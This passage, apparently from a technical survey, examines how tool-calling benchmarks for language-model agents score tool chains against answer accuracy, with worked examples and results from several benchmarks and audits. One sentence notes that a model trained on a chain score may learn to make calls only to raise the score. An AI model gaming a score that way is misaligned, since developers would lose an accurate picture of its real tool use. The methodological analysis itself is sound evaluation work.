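The strictest option is exact match. In FinMCP-Bench, the exact match rate is the share of questions on which the model calls the same tools as the reference, grouped into the same steps. The order of calls within a step doesn't matter. On questions that need several tools, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had a Tool F1 of 69.42% but an exact match rate of 10.62%. The references for these questions average 7.32 calls, so a model has many opportunities to depart from them.

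The main argument for ignoring order is that it often doesn't matter. A model that compares the revenues of two companies can look up either one first, but the longest common subsequence would penalize a lookup order that differs from the reference as much as it penalizes simulating before disconnecting the line. *Beyond APIs* (2026), a test in which models choose physical tools for a task, handles this by giving each tool a step number. Tools with the same number may come in any order, but tools from an earlier step must come first.

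### Links and turns

Another way to separate harmless from harmful changes of order is to score the links between calls. A link exists when one call uses another's output. *TaskBench* (2023) introduced a node F1 for the tools and an edge F1 for their connections, and found that edge scores were about 20% lower for all models. You and colleagues use the same idea in ToolLIFT, a method for planning tool calls. For each question, they compute

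node F1 = 2 × shared tool names / (names in the model's plan + names in the reference)

link F1 = 2 × shared links / (links in the model's plan + links in the reference)

Suppose `disconnect_line` takes the loaded network and returns a changed copy, `run_power_flow` takes a network and returns results, and `read_lowest_voltage` takes those results. The reference chain then has three links, each from one call to the next. In the sixth run, the model gives the original network to both `disconnect_line` and `run_power_flow`. This run's chain also has three links, but one goes to `run_power_flow` from `load_network` instead of from `disconnect_line`. Two links match, so link F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67, while node F1 is 1.00. Swapping the order of two independent calls would not lower either score.

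Node F1 and link F1 can differ widely. On a set of everyday tasks, DFSDT, an older search method, had a node F1 of 90.99% but a link F1 of 22.43% when using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It evidently chose most of the right tools but connected them badly. In one example from You and colleagues, the user wants a transcript converted to a PDF and emailed. A competing method, ToolRL, planned to print the transcript and then send the unconverted version.

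Links can be scored only if the calls record where their inputs come from. Many simulators keep the current network in memory, so `run_power_flow` needs no argument, and a program that derives links from arguments would find none in the line 12 task. You et al. set link F1 to 1 when both sets of links are empty, so a model that made no calls would still get a link F1 of 1 on this task. The same rule may explain why, in their ToolAlpaca results, the ToolNet method had a link F1 of 50.97% but a node F1 of only 30.41% with the same Qwen model, even though a link can match only if both of its tools do.

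*TOMORI* (2026), which scores edits to audio mixes, avoids such unearned marks by counting nodes and links together and computing a single F1, so absent links contribute nothing. By this method, the sixth run has six matches out of seven items on each side and scores 0.86.

AuditKIT also looks at turns, where a turn is the set of calls that a model makes in one response. For a question that compares two companies, the reference might put both revenue lookups in the first turn and a `compare` call in the second. A model that makes all three calls at once can have a call F1 of 1.00 when the program ignores arguments, but it wrote the `compare` call before it knew either revenue. AuditKIT detects this with two further scores:

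- **Parallel recall** is the share of groups of independent calls that the model made together in one turn.
- **Parallel precision** is the share of turns with several matched calls in which those calls really belong together.

The model that makes all three calls at once has a parallel recall of 1 and a parallel precision of 0. A model that makes the three calls in separate turns has a parallel recall of 0. It is slower, but its answer may be just as good, so a low parallel recall isn't necessarily a failure.

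### Averaging over questions

To get an overall score, the program can compute F1 for each question and average the results, or it can pool the calls from all questions and compute F1 once. Suppose a model makes the only expected call on one question, and no calls on another that expects nine. Its F1 is 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.50. Pooling gives one match from one call made and ten expected, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 10), or 0.18.

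ToolLIFT averages scores over questions. FinMCP-Bench's definitions don't specify a method, but its results fit pooling, which counts tools across all questions before computing the scores. On the 145 questions that need one tool, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had a recall of 70.34%, a precision of 40.96% and an exact match rate of 55.17%. Precision is 1 on each exactly matched question, so the average precision over questions would be at least 55.17%. The figures fit a pooled count of 102 correct tools out of 249 chosen. The model matched 80 questions exactly and chose the other 169 tools on the remaining 65 questions.

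A few questions with many unnecessary calls can therefore lower the whole pooled score. The model's Tool F1 on these questions is 51.78%, but averaging the scores of individual questions would give at least 55%. Pooling also gives more weight to questions that need more calls. Single-tool questions make up 24% of FinMCP-Bench but only about 5% of its expected calls.

ComplexFuncBench also pools calls over all questions. Its Call Accuracy is the number of correct calls divided by the total number of calls, so it isn't an F1. Zhong and colleagues also report a success rate for whole tasks. On requests that combine several areas, such as flights and hotels, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 70% of calls right but completed only 38% of the tasks.

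Averaging over questions usually fits better when the claim is about how often a model can carry out a task. Builders can still choose between partial and full credit for each question. *UniToolCall* (2026) uses both, with a flexible score equal to the share of a question's calls that are correct and a strict score that is zero if any call is wrong. It averages both scores over questions.

### Questions that expect no calls

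A model should answer some questions without calling a tool, so their reference chain is empty. If the model correctly makes no calls, F1 is 0/0, and the test's builder has to choose a score. The natural rule is the one in *TOMORI*, which gives a score of 1 when the predicted and reference graphs are both empty and 0 when only one is. Under this rule, a model that makes any tool call on these questions scores 0.

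*ARCHER* replaces a zero denominator with 1. Precision and recall are therefore both 0 when no calls were expected and none were made, so a correct decision not to call a tool scores the same as a complete failure.

Other conventions give a model credit for making no calls. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) sets precision to 1 if the model makes no call. F1 is still 0 when the question expected calls, because recall is 0. But if precision were reported alone, a model that never used a tool would have a perfect score. Verma and colleagues similarly give full marks for arguments when there are no calls to check. On the line 12 task, a model that made no calls would get 1 for arguments and 0 on their other three scores, for an average of 0.25.

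It's best to report questions with empty reference chains separately. If they make up a quarter of a test, a model that never calls a tool has an average F1 of 0.25, and a reader can't distinguish it from a model that is bad at everything. Arora and colleagues separate them when comparing two sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions from BFCL. On 100 questions needing a single call, the 7B and 14B models both had an F1 of 0.980. On 100 questions that none of the tools could answer, the 7B model scored 0.590 and the 14B model 0.710, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

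An empty trace can also mean that recording failed. AuditKIT leaves a run unscored if the record of its tool calls is unavailable, which is safer than assuming the model made no calls.

### Making required steps a condition of credit

F1 gives every expected call the same weight. In the line 12 task, the model that skips `run_power_flow` scores 0.86, while the one that runs the full chain and checks its work twice scores 0.80. An engineer would prefer the second model, because the first has no simulated voltages to base an answer on.

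Changing the formula can reverse this order. The table compares the two runs under several scores, with the extra checks placed at the end of the chain. Intersection over union, which *MTU-Bench* uses, divides the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both lists. Verma and colleagues' tool-selection score is 1 − (missing names + extra names) / expected names. Their coverage score is a form of recall that ignores extra calls. F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, is 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

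| Score | `run_power_flow` skipped | Two extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Tool selection (Verma and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Common subsequence / longer sequence | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Common subsequence / reference chain | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Coverage (Verma and colleagues) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F2 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The last three scores put the careful model first, but none of the seven formulas accounts for which call is missing. When calls are matched by name, a run without `run_power_flow` has the same F1 as one without `read_lowest_voltage`, even if the model in the second run read the voltage from another function's output.

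A more direct repair is to make the required steps a condition of credit:

score = F1 if the trace contains every required step, and 0 otherwise

For the line 12 task, the condition could be that a power flow succeeds with only line 12 out of service. Four of the seven runs then score 0: the three without a simulation and the one that simulated the intact network. The full chain still scores 1.00 and the careful model 0.80. The model that ignored the result also still scores 1.00, because the condition covers only what the model ran. Cao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Tool-Calling F1 in FinTrace, 0.896, but scored only 3.23 out of 5 for its use of the information it had retrieved.

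Some tests already use a condition like this. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains models to write tools, then tests each tool on 16 questions. An answer counts only if the model produced it through a successful tool call, so the model can't earn credit for a poor tool by working out the answer itself. *VAKRA* (2026) runs a model's calls again and checks whether they return the expected information. It judges the final answer only if the run passes this check. *UniACE* (2026) instructs a language-model judge to accept extra helper calls but to treat a missing critical call as a separate fault.

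The drawback is that someone has to specify which steps are required, since the reference chain may also contain calls that aren't. The accuracy measure in You et al. effectively treats every reference call as required and ignores extra ones, so it would fail a model that took a different valid route.

Before scoring, Zhong and colleagues reduced the number of tool chains that could answer each request. Annotators chose the shortest chain and removed functions with overlapping purposes. For example, two Booking.com functions can each supply a city's coordinates, so no question comes with both. This makes it much clearer which calls a model needs, but the annotation takes skill, and real users' tools often overlap.

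Liu and colleagues use a program to search for shorter tool chains before accepting a chemistry question, but they don't require models to follow the reference chain. If a model finds a correct solution with fewer calls, they accept the answer and count the shorter route as more efficient. Their tool score is the share of expected tool names that appear in the trace, and they use it only as an additional diagnostic.

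Deciding which steps are required takes less work when many questions share a structure. Zhong and colleagues wrote 100 template chains and turned each into ten questions with different places, dates and other details, so 100 decisions would cover all 1,000 questions. The 100 questions about disconnected lines would need only one decision. A test with 100 unrelated tasks would need 100 decisions, preferably made by people who know the subject well enough to think of other ways to reach the answer.

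## Where tool-chain scores and answer accuracy disagree

A test that records both a tool-chain score and answer accuracy can sort runs into four groups. The scores disagree in two of them, where a run has a high tool-chain score but a wrong answer, or a low tool-chain score but a right answer. The disagreement may come from the model or from a fault in one of the scores.

### Four combinations of answer and chain

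The table shows the four groups for the line 12 question, where the right answer is "no". A chain is good here if its function names match those in the reference chain.

| Answer | Chain | Example | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | The model makes all four calls, reads 0.97 and replies "no" | The model ignored the result and happened to be right |
| Wrong | Good | The model makes all four calls, takes 0.97 for a breach and replies "yes" | The model passed a wrong argument, the answer was in an unexpected format, or the answer key is wrong |
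| Right | Poor | The model makes no calls and replies "no" | The model took a valid route that differs from the reference chain |
| Wrong | Poor | The model makes no calls and replies "yes" | A tool failed and the model could not continue |

A model can reach the right answer through a poor tool chain, which can inflate its accuracy score. It can also make the expected calls and still give the user a wrong answer. Both cases are reasons not to rely on one score alone, but evidence that one occurs doesn't show that the other does.

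Most studies publish only the two averages and not the size of each group. The averages still set limits. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a good chain on 60. At least 20 of the right answers must then have a poor chain, since there are only 60 good chains. The number could be as high as 40, if 20 of the good chains ended in a wrong answer. If A is accuracy and G is the share of good chains, then

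A − G ≤ share of questions with a right answer and a poor chain ≤ the smaller of A and 1 − G

If G is larger than A, the lower limit is 0, and at least G − A of the questions have a good chain but a wrong answer.

### Chain matches and right answers in TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores on practical tasks. It has 1,228 tools and 5,670 queries in ten areas, including travel, finance and music. The tools are real web services, and the reference chains contain from three to more than ten of them. Calls in parallel queries are independent of one another, while later calls in sequential queries need the results of earlier ones.

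Each parallel query has a simple version that states what the user wants and a hard version that only hints at it. A hard query might mention hotels with a "good record" instead of asking the model to sort hotels by review score. The researchers also removed tools that duplicated others, so there are fewer valid ways to reach each answer.

Exact match is the share of queries on which the model called exactly the reference tools, regardless of the arguments it used. Inclusion is the average share of the reference tools that the model called. Accuracy is the share of final answers that a language model judged to match the reference answer. The table gives results for seven of the ten models, in percent.

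| Model | Hard: exact match | Hard: inclusion | Hard: accuracy | Sequential: exact match | Sequential: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 44.2 | 65.2 | 49.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.0 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 21.6 | 53.8 | 26.3 | 61.3 | 65.2 |
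| gpt-oss-120B | 17.4 | 55.9 | 38.7 | 53.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT5-mini | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 |

The two scores rank the models differently. On sequential queries, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the most tool chains, while Gemini-2.5-pro, fifth on chains, gave the most correct answers. The top five models are within 1.8 points of each other on chains, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. The reversal is clearer on the hard queries, where Gemini-2.5-flash matched more chains than GPT5-mini but had 11.7 points lower answer accuracy.

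GPT5-mini answered 38.0% of the hard queries correctly but matched the reference chain on only 15.5%, so it must have answered at least 22.5% correctly without matching the chain. That is at least 59% of its correct answers. The same minimum share is 55% for gpt-oss-120B and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These models may have called every tool they needed, since a single extra tool breaks an exact match. He and colleagues found that redundant calls were common. For a question about Zurich's airport, for example, a model also fetched the codes of every airport in the database. GPT5-mini's inclusion of 58.9% is consistent with it having called every reference tool on all the queries it answered correctly, with an extra tool on many of them, but it is equally consistent with answers that lacked important calls.

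Another experiment comes closer to testing this. Claude-4 received 20 tools picked by a search program instead of all the tools for a query's area. On the hard queries, one such program found only 58.5% of the reference tools. Claude-4's exact match fell from 44.5% to 3.1%, and its accuracy fell by about half, from 51.7% to 26.4%. So at least 88% of its remaining right answers came without a matching chain. A lenient judge may account for some of them, but Claude-4 could probably answer some queries without all the expected tools.

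Changing how a model is run can also raise its tool-chain score while lowering its answer accuracy. ReAct, for example, has the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. With ReAct, Claude-4's tool-chain exact match on the hard queries rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its answer accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%. He and colleagues describe ReAct as a consistent improvement in tool use, but someone choosing a system for its answers would do better to run Claude-4 without it on these queries.

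### What a moderate correlation shows

In *TerraBench*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how closely tool-use scores follow the quality of numerical answers. The benchmark has 403 tasks about weather, air quality, agriculture and other Earth-science subjects. Models can use 77 tools, including satellite imagery, maps and simulators of crops, buildings and traffic. Many reference runs have 50 to 60 steps.

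The answer score, NumScore, gives partial credit for near misses. If n is the error divided by the largest error allowed, then

NumScore = 1 if n ≤ 1, and 2^−(n − 1) otherwise

For example, if the tolerance for a temperature is 0.5 °C, an answer that is off by 1.5 °C has n = 3 and scores 0.25.

| Tool-use score | Correlation with NumScore |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 0.359 |
| Order of calls | 0.357 |
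| F1 over groups of tools | 0.328 |
| Arguments | 0.193 |

A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that can be predicted from the other with a straight line. The F1 over groups of tools, the closest of the four to a tool-chain F1, accounts for about 11% of the variation in NumScore (0.328² ≈ 0.11), and the argument score accounts for about 4%.

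So better chains tend to go with better answers, but the correlations don't show that the chains are the cause, because an easy task may raise both scores. Good chains with wrong answers and poor chains with right answers both weaken the correlations, so the correlations can't be used to tell these cases apart. Answer scores were also low throughout, which may weaken the correlations further. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 28.4 out of 100 on NumScore.

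Wrong argument values occur in nearly every run, so they are of little use for predicting which runs will fail. The weak result for arguments is therefore compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that wrong values appeared in 69.5% to 96.8% of each model's failed tasks.

The correlations probably compare individual tasks. Across the average scores of the 17 models, tool selection and NumScore correlate at about 0.86. A tool-use score can therefore be a good guide to which models are stronger overall even if it doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular answer is right. Even so, Gemma 4 26B-A4B had a slightly higher overall tool-use score than GPT-5.4 (41.8 against 41.1) but a much lower NumScore (4.5 against 12.3).

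### Good chains with wrong answers

Many TerraBench failures had little to do with choosing tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrong tools in 27.5% of its failed tasks and gave a number outside the allowed range in 84.6%, so in at least 57% it gave a wrong number without choosing wrong tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the required answer format or got it wrong in 85.1% of its failed tasks, and an answer that the scoring program can't read earns no credit.

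Models also failed this way on He and colleagues' sequential queries. Six of the ten models matched the chain more often than they answered correctly. For Qwen3-235B the difference was 3.3 points, so at least 3.3% of the queries had a matching chain and a wrong answer. The true share may be much higher, because right answers with non-matching chains would reduce the difference.

With PHREEQC, the chemistry simulator, Zhang and colleagues could locate the mistake more exactly. They stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs, each after its first successful simulation, and continued each run in two ways, with the simulator's report either in the conversation or in a file. The model could read files and answer but could not simulate again. Over three repeats, it got 71.2% right with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the report in a file. The simulations were identical, so a score that counted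 only simulation calls would have been the same for both.

One cause of the disagreement was careless copying, which turned a pH of 2.75065 into 2.750. In some runs where the report was in a file, cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding would lead a model to a wrong option. GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

Zhang and colleagues found that telling the models to round correctly did not help, but telling them to take the value from the official report did. Among runs in which GPT-5.2 had seen the correct value, the share with a right answer rose from 83.5% to 98.8%. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 81.6%, although its simulations produced the correct value no more often than before. Reading a different file can therefore raise a model's accuracy by eight points without any improvement in how it runs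 the simulator.

### Human labels on single steps

A run that departs from the reference chain may still be sound, because the chain gives only one route to the answer. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had people judge individual steps instead. The benchmark has 485 questions that need several dependent calls to tools such as web search, a calculator and stock-price lookups. FireFunction-V1, a language model, worked through the questions while annotators checked its plan and every step. They accepted any reasonable step toward the answer. If a step was wrong, they corrected it and the model continued from there.

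This produced 1,731 labels that show exactly where a chain went wrong and what would have been better. The annotators could also accept a chain that nobody had planned, which F1 against a fixed reference would penalize.

Nath and colleagues then tested whether other models could recognize the human corrections. Each model was shown a faulty step and its correction and had to choose the better one. According to Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, the model makes each choice twice, with the order of the steps reversed the second time, and gets half a point if it declares a tie or picks the same position both times.

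| Model | Right final answers (%) | Choosing the corrected step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61.8 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 46.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.7 | 70.8 |

Among these 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 70B were better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at recognizing a good step but worse at reaching the answer. Llama's accuracy was low partly because the Llama models sometimes stopped early or wrote tool calls in the wrong format.

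However, the step score doesn't measure these models' own tool chains. The labels are for FireFunction-V1's runs, so they can't show whether Claude's or Mistral's right answers came from sound chains. Scale AI ranks models by final answers because it says these test "actual tool calling capabilities". That assumes right answers and good tool use go together, which Scale AI could have tested by also having annotators label each model's own runs.

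A training experiment by Nath and colleagues suggests that the quality of a model's steps is a useful clue to whether its answer is right. They trained one kind of scoring model on judgments of single steps, written by a language model rather than people, and another kind on final answers alone. Each scoring model then picked the most promising of several runs on the same question. The models trained on steps picked a run with the right answer 19% more often when the runs came from an ordinary model, and 11% more often when they came from a model with extra training.

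### Missing simulations and expert ratings

In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) studied how missing or badly chosen simulations affect answers. Their system recommends changes to a crystallization process used to make medicines. Several agents based on GPT-4o work out what the user needs, plan experiments and run a simulator. In each experiment, they change one setting, such as the cooling rate, keep the others fixed and compare the result with the original process.

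The simulation calls had no fixed reference chain, so people decided which simulations were necessary. Precision was the share of the system's simulations that were appropriate, and recall was the share of the necessary simulations that the system ran. Two senior specialists rated correctness and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows averages over five tasks, and the F1 values are calculated from the precision and recall.

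| Version of the system | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% | 64% | 0.76 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Without requirement analysis | 65% | 69% | 0.67 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Without the simulator | – | – | – | below 3.0 | below 3.0 |

Without the agent that analyzes the user's requirements, the system produced 30 simulation results instead of 17. Recall rose by five points, but precision fell by 29 and both ratings dropped. The system was running more simulations with less guidance on what to find out. The complete version got good ratings although it missed about a third of the necessary simulations, so its recommendations were evidently useful without a full tool chain.

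The specialists found recommendations made without a simulator too vague to use. In one task, the user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometers. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested cooling at 3 °C per hour instead of 5.25, because slower cooling would give crystals more time to grow. This sounded reasonable, but in the simulation the faster rate gave larger crystals.

Five tasks are too few for precise comparisons. The specialists also read the whole reasoning process, so seeing whether the system had used a simulator may have influenced their ratings. A specific recommendation is also much harder to guess than a "yes" or "no".

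### Whether skipping a simulation raises accuracy

The studies show that models give some right answers without making the expected tool calls. But no published benchmark appears to report both tool-chain F1 and exact match on simulation questions and find that accuracy rises when models skip the simulation.

Several benchmarks have parts of the necessary design. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* pairs a "Tool-set F1" with the share of reference numbers that the model got right. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses questions that need the same kind of call many times. It scores whether the model made every call separately from whether its combined answer was right, because a model that writes a program to make the calls may answer from memory without running them all. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), models look for pairs of failures that would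 overload a power grid. A hidden program recomputes the physics, and the evaluation also considers whether evidence supports the model's report.

The best evidence about simulation questions is still the PHREEQC study, where 5% to 31% of right numerical answers came from models that had never seen the correct value. *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about images, found a similar problem in models' written reasoning steps, not their tool calls. Models with high accuracy often had shortcut rates above 39%.

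Models usually answer the same questions more accurately with a simulation than without it, so these results don't mean that the models would have scored lower if they had simulated properly. All the models in the power-network test by Tripathi and colleagues did much better with the simulator, as did five of the six in the 200-question PHREEQC test by Zhang and colleagues. When Sun and colleagues asked models to use tools sparingly, average accuracy fell. In TerraBench, GPT-5.5 used simulation tools in only about 0.28% of its calls, and the tasks built around simulators were the hardest for the models overall.

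Gemini 3 Flash was the exception in the PHREEQC test. It would have scored higher by skipping the simulation because it had trouble with the output file, not because the questions had an easy shortcut.

Comparing the questions on which a model chose to simulate with those on which it didn't would not show whether simulating improves accuracy, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Suppose a model skips the simulation on 50 easy questions and gets 90% right, then simulates on 50 hard ones and gets 60% right. Its accuracy is 30 points higher without the simulator, even if using the simulator would have raised its accuracy on the easy questions to 95%. A fair experiment would run every question both ways, with the simulation required in one run and unavailable in the other, and report the results for all four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong tool chain.

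The result would depend heavily on the questions. On the 100 questions about disconnected lines, a model that always answered "no" without simulating would get 90 right, five more than a model that simulated every time and got 85 right.

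## How a tool-chain score can misjudge a model

Unlike answer accuracy, a tool-chain score shows when a model gets right answers without calling any tools. But a sound run can score low because the model took a different route from the reference chain, and a run can get full marks even though the model ignored every tool result. When developers use such a score in training, the model may learn to make calls only because they raise the score.

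### Valid routes that the reference chain leaves out

A model might make the first three expected calls for line 12, including `run_power_flow`, then find the lowest voltage with `list_voltages` instead of `read_lowest_voltage`. Three of its four calls match the reference chain, so its F1 is 0.75. A model that makes every expected call except `run_power_flow` scores higher, at 0.86, even though it never simulates anything.

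In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe five real cases of this kind from the multi-turn part of BFCL v4. They found the cases while testing their own tool-calling system, also named Forethought. The benchmark's scoring program failed all five runs, although the researchers considered them correct. The table's last column gives the F1 each run would get from comparing function names.

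| Request | Reference chain | Calls the system made | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and book a flight from Los Angeles to New York | `get_flight_cost`, `book_flight` | Two airport look-ups, `get_flight_cost`, `authenticate_travel`, `book_flight` | 0.57 |
| Book a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles | `get_flight_cost`, `book_flight` | Two airport look-ups, `authenticate_travel`, `get_flight_cost`, `book_flight` | 0.57 |
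| Post a tweet that names two files | `post_tweet` | `posting_get_login_status`, `post_tweet` | 0.67 |
| Find "draft" files in the folder ResearchDocs | `find` | `ls`, `cd`, `find` | 0.50 |
| Track down a support ticket | `get_ticket` | `get_user_tickets` | 0.00 |

In the flight requests, the users named cities, but the reference calls contain airport codes such as LAX. The system looked up the codes, and each look-up lowers its F1. The ticket run gets 0 even though the list it fetched included the right ticket.

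Bhat and colleagues cautiously still counted a run as a failure if it took an action that nobody had requested and that changed something. Some of their cases are still debatable. The `cd` call leaves the session in a different folder, which could affect the next request. In the first flight case, the user had already supplied an access token, so it isn't obvious why the system had to authenticate again. An extra read-only call would lower an F1 score, but it doesn't fail a turn in the checker code that Kovalenko and Redchych examined, so the tweet run may have failed for some other reason, such as a small difference in the text.

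Bhat and colleagues had three experts review the failed BFCL v4 runs of every system in their comparison. After the corrections, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought, the researchers' own system, rose from 73.0% to 91.5%, overtaking Claude Opus 4.7 without it, which rose from 77.0% to 85.5%. But reviewing only failures can raise scores and not lower them, because any false passes stay in. The corrections also favored Forethought, adding 17 to 26 points with it and 5 to 17.5 without it across the five models tested both ways. That may be because Forethought makes many setup calls that the references omit, or because the reviewers were lenient toward it. The researchers don't claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's development, and no outsider has checked the corrected labels.

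### An audit of four benchmark families

Vaghasiya and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Forethought, counted scoring errors in 496 runs from four families of tool-calling benchmarks. Kimi-K2.6 produced the runs on τ²-Bench Retail, a customer-service test that succeeded τ-bench, and MiniMax-M2.7 produced the rest. Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing the traces, about 11 minutes per task, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

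| Benchmark | Scoring method | Runs | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Form of calls and state of the simulated services | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight are false fails and three are false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this split for the other 81 disagreements.

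None of the four benchmarks uses a tool-chain F1 as its official score, so 18.5% is not an error rate for chain scores. The causes of error listed in the audit include "trajectory lock-in", where a checker accepts only one route, and answer-only scoring, where a judge accepts a final reply without verifying the tool use behind it. A chain score makes the first problem worse and helps with the second, so it matters a lot which is more common, but the audit doesn't count how often either occurs.

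The checker failed 25 of 50 multi-turn BFCL runs. Of these, 20 had a mismatch in the state of the services and five had a turn without a response. Some of the mismatches were real, because the model had left out a necessary action. Others came from punctuation, from fields unrelated to the task, or from the checker stopping before the model corrected itself.

Two cases that the audit lists under τ²-Bench Retail support chain scores. In one, a user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The model made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708 ($402 + $306). It failed because the checker looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that wrongly included canceled flights. A chain score would have given this run full marks. In the other case, a user wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the conversation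 to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark counted this as a pass because the database hadn't changed and no rule required the return. A check for the missing call would have caught the error.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, or from 55 to 73 of the 95 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For comparison, if every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing on each run, the standard deviation would be

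√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which should make the total vary less than this, so the observed variation is surprisingly large. Many verdicts may have been close to random, or something such as an unavailable service may have affected whole runs at once.

Part of the variation comes from the model, which acts differently on each run, and part from the judge. The judging model writes and applies a new list of criteria for every task in every run, using the benchmark's human-written steps only as a fallback. Judging the same stored traces repeatedly would separate the two sources, but the audit didn't do this. A tool-chain F1 with a fixed reference has no judging noise, since the same trace always gets the same score. However, a lower score on one run may still mean only that the model took a different valid route.

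### Accepting more than one route

A test builder can write several reference chains for a question and give each run its best score:

score = the highest F1 between the trace and any accepted chain

Adding a second chain that ends in `list_voltages` raises the score of the valid run in this section's opening example from 0.75 to 1.00, while the run without a simulation stays at 0.86. But the number of chains grows quickly. If three steps can each be done in two ways, there are eight chains, and the builder has to think of all the alternatives. An added chain can also raise a score but never lower it, so a carelessly chosen one gives credit to unsound runs.

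Another option is a minimal reference that lists only the required steps, with alternatives where two functions do the same job. For the support ticket, the requirement would be "`get_ticket` or `get_user_tickets`". For line 12, it would be a successful power flow with only that line out of service, followed by any call that returns the resulting voltages. Both valid routes meet this requirement, and the run without a simulation doesn't. A minimal reference also avoids F1's equal weighting of steps, but it doesn't measure wasted calls, so the builder should report their number separately.

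Builders can look for missing routes by reading runs that have the right answer but a low chain score. Some will be lucky guesses, but others will be solutions the builders hadn't considered. Reading only these runs would introduce a bias like the one in the Forethought review, so the sample should also include some runs with high chain scores.

### An exact-match score that allows extra calls

Sometimes the reference chain is fine but the formula doesn't measure what its name suggests. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, test models on 248 questions about satellite images and other Earth data, with 104 tools. Experts solved each question with a short program, and the functions in that program form the reference chain. One of the chain scores is called Tool-Exact-Match. If m is the number of expected calls, and ℓ is the number of calls at the start of the trace that match the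 reference one by one, then

Tool-Exact-Match = ℓ / m

The count stops at the first difference, but a model that completes the whole reference chain has ℓ = m and scores 1, regardless of what it does next. Feng and colleagues are therefore only partly right to attribute low scores to irrelevant steps, because extra steps after the reference chain do not lower the score.

Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, propose dividing by the longer of the two chains. If n is the number of calls the model made, then

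repaired score = ℓ / max(m, n)

This equals 1 only if the two chains are identical. The table shows the results of both formulas, and of an F1 over function names, for the line 12 task.

| Trace | Tool-Exact-Match | Repaired | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four expected calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The four expected calls, then two extra checks | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One extra check just before the simulation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
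| One extra check before everything else | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Only `load_network` and `disconnect_line` | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The repair makes a perfect score mean what it should. However, a model that starts with a harmless check still gets 0, while a model that stops before simulating gets 0.50.

To see how often this matters, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar set their method in advance and re-scored published Earth-Agent runs, which covered 59 questions about ordinary color images and 26 combinations of model and prompt. Of 1,532 runs, 218 (14.2%) had scored 1 without matching the reference chain. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7.6% to 21.8%, because there are few questions. Re-scoring reversed nine of the 325 pairwise comparisons between combinations, including the one for first place, where DeepSeek-V3.1 with step-by-step instructions fell behind GPT-4o without them. This reversal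 for first place held when the researchers left out any single question.

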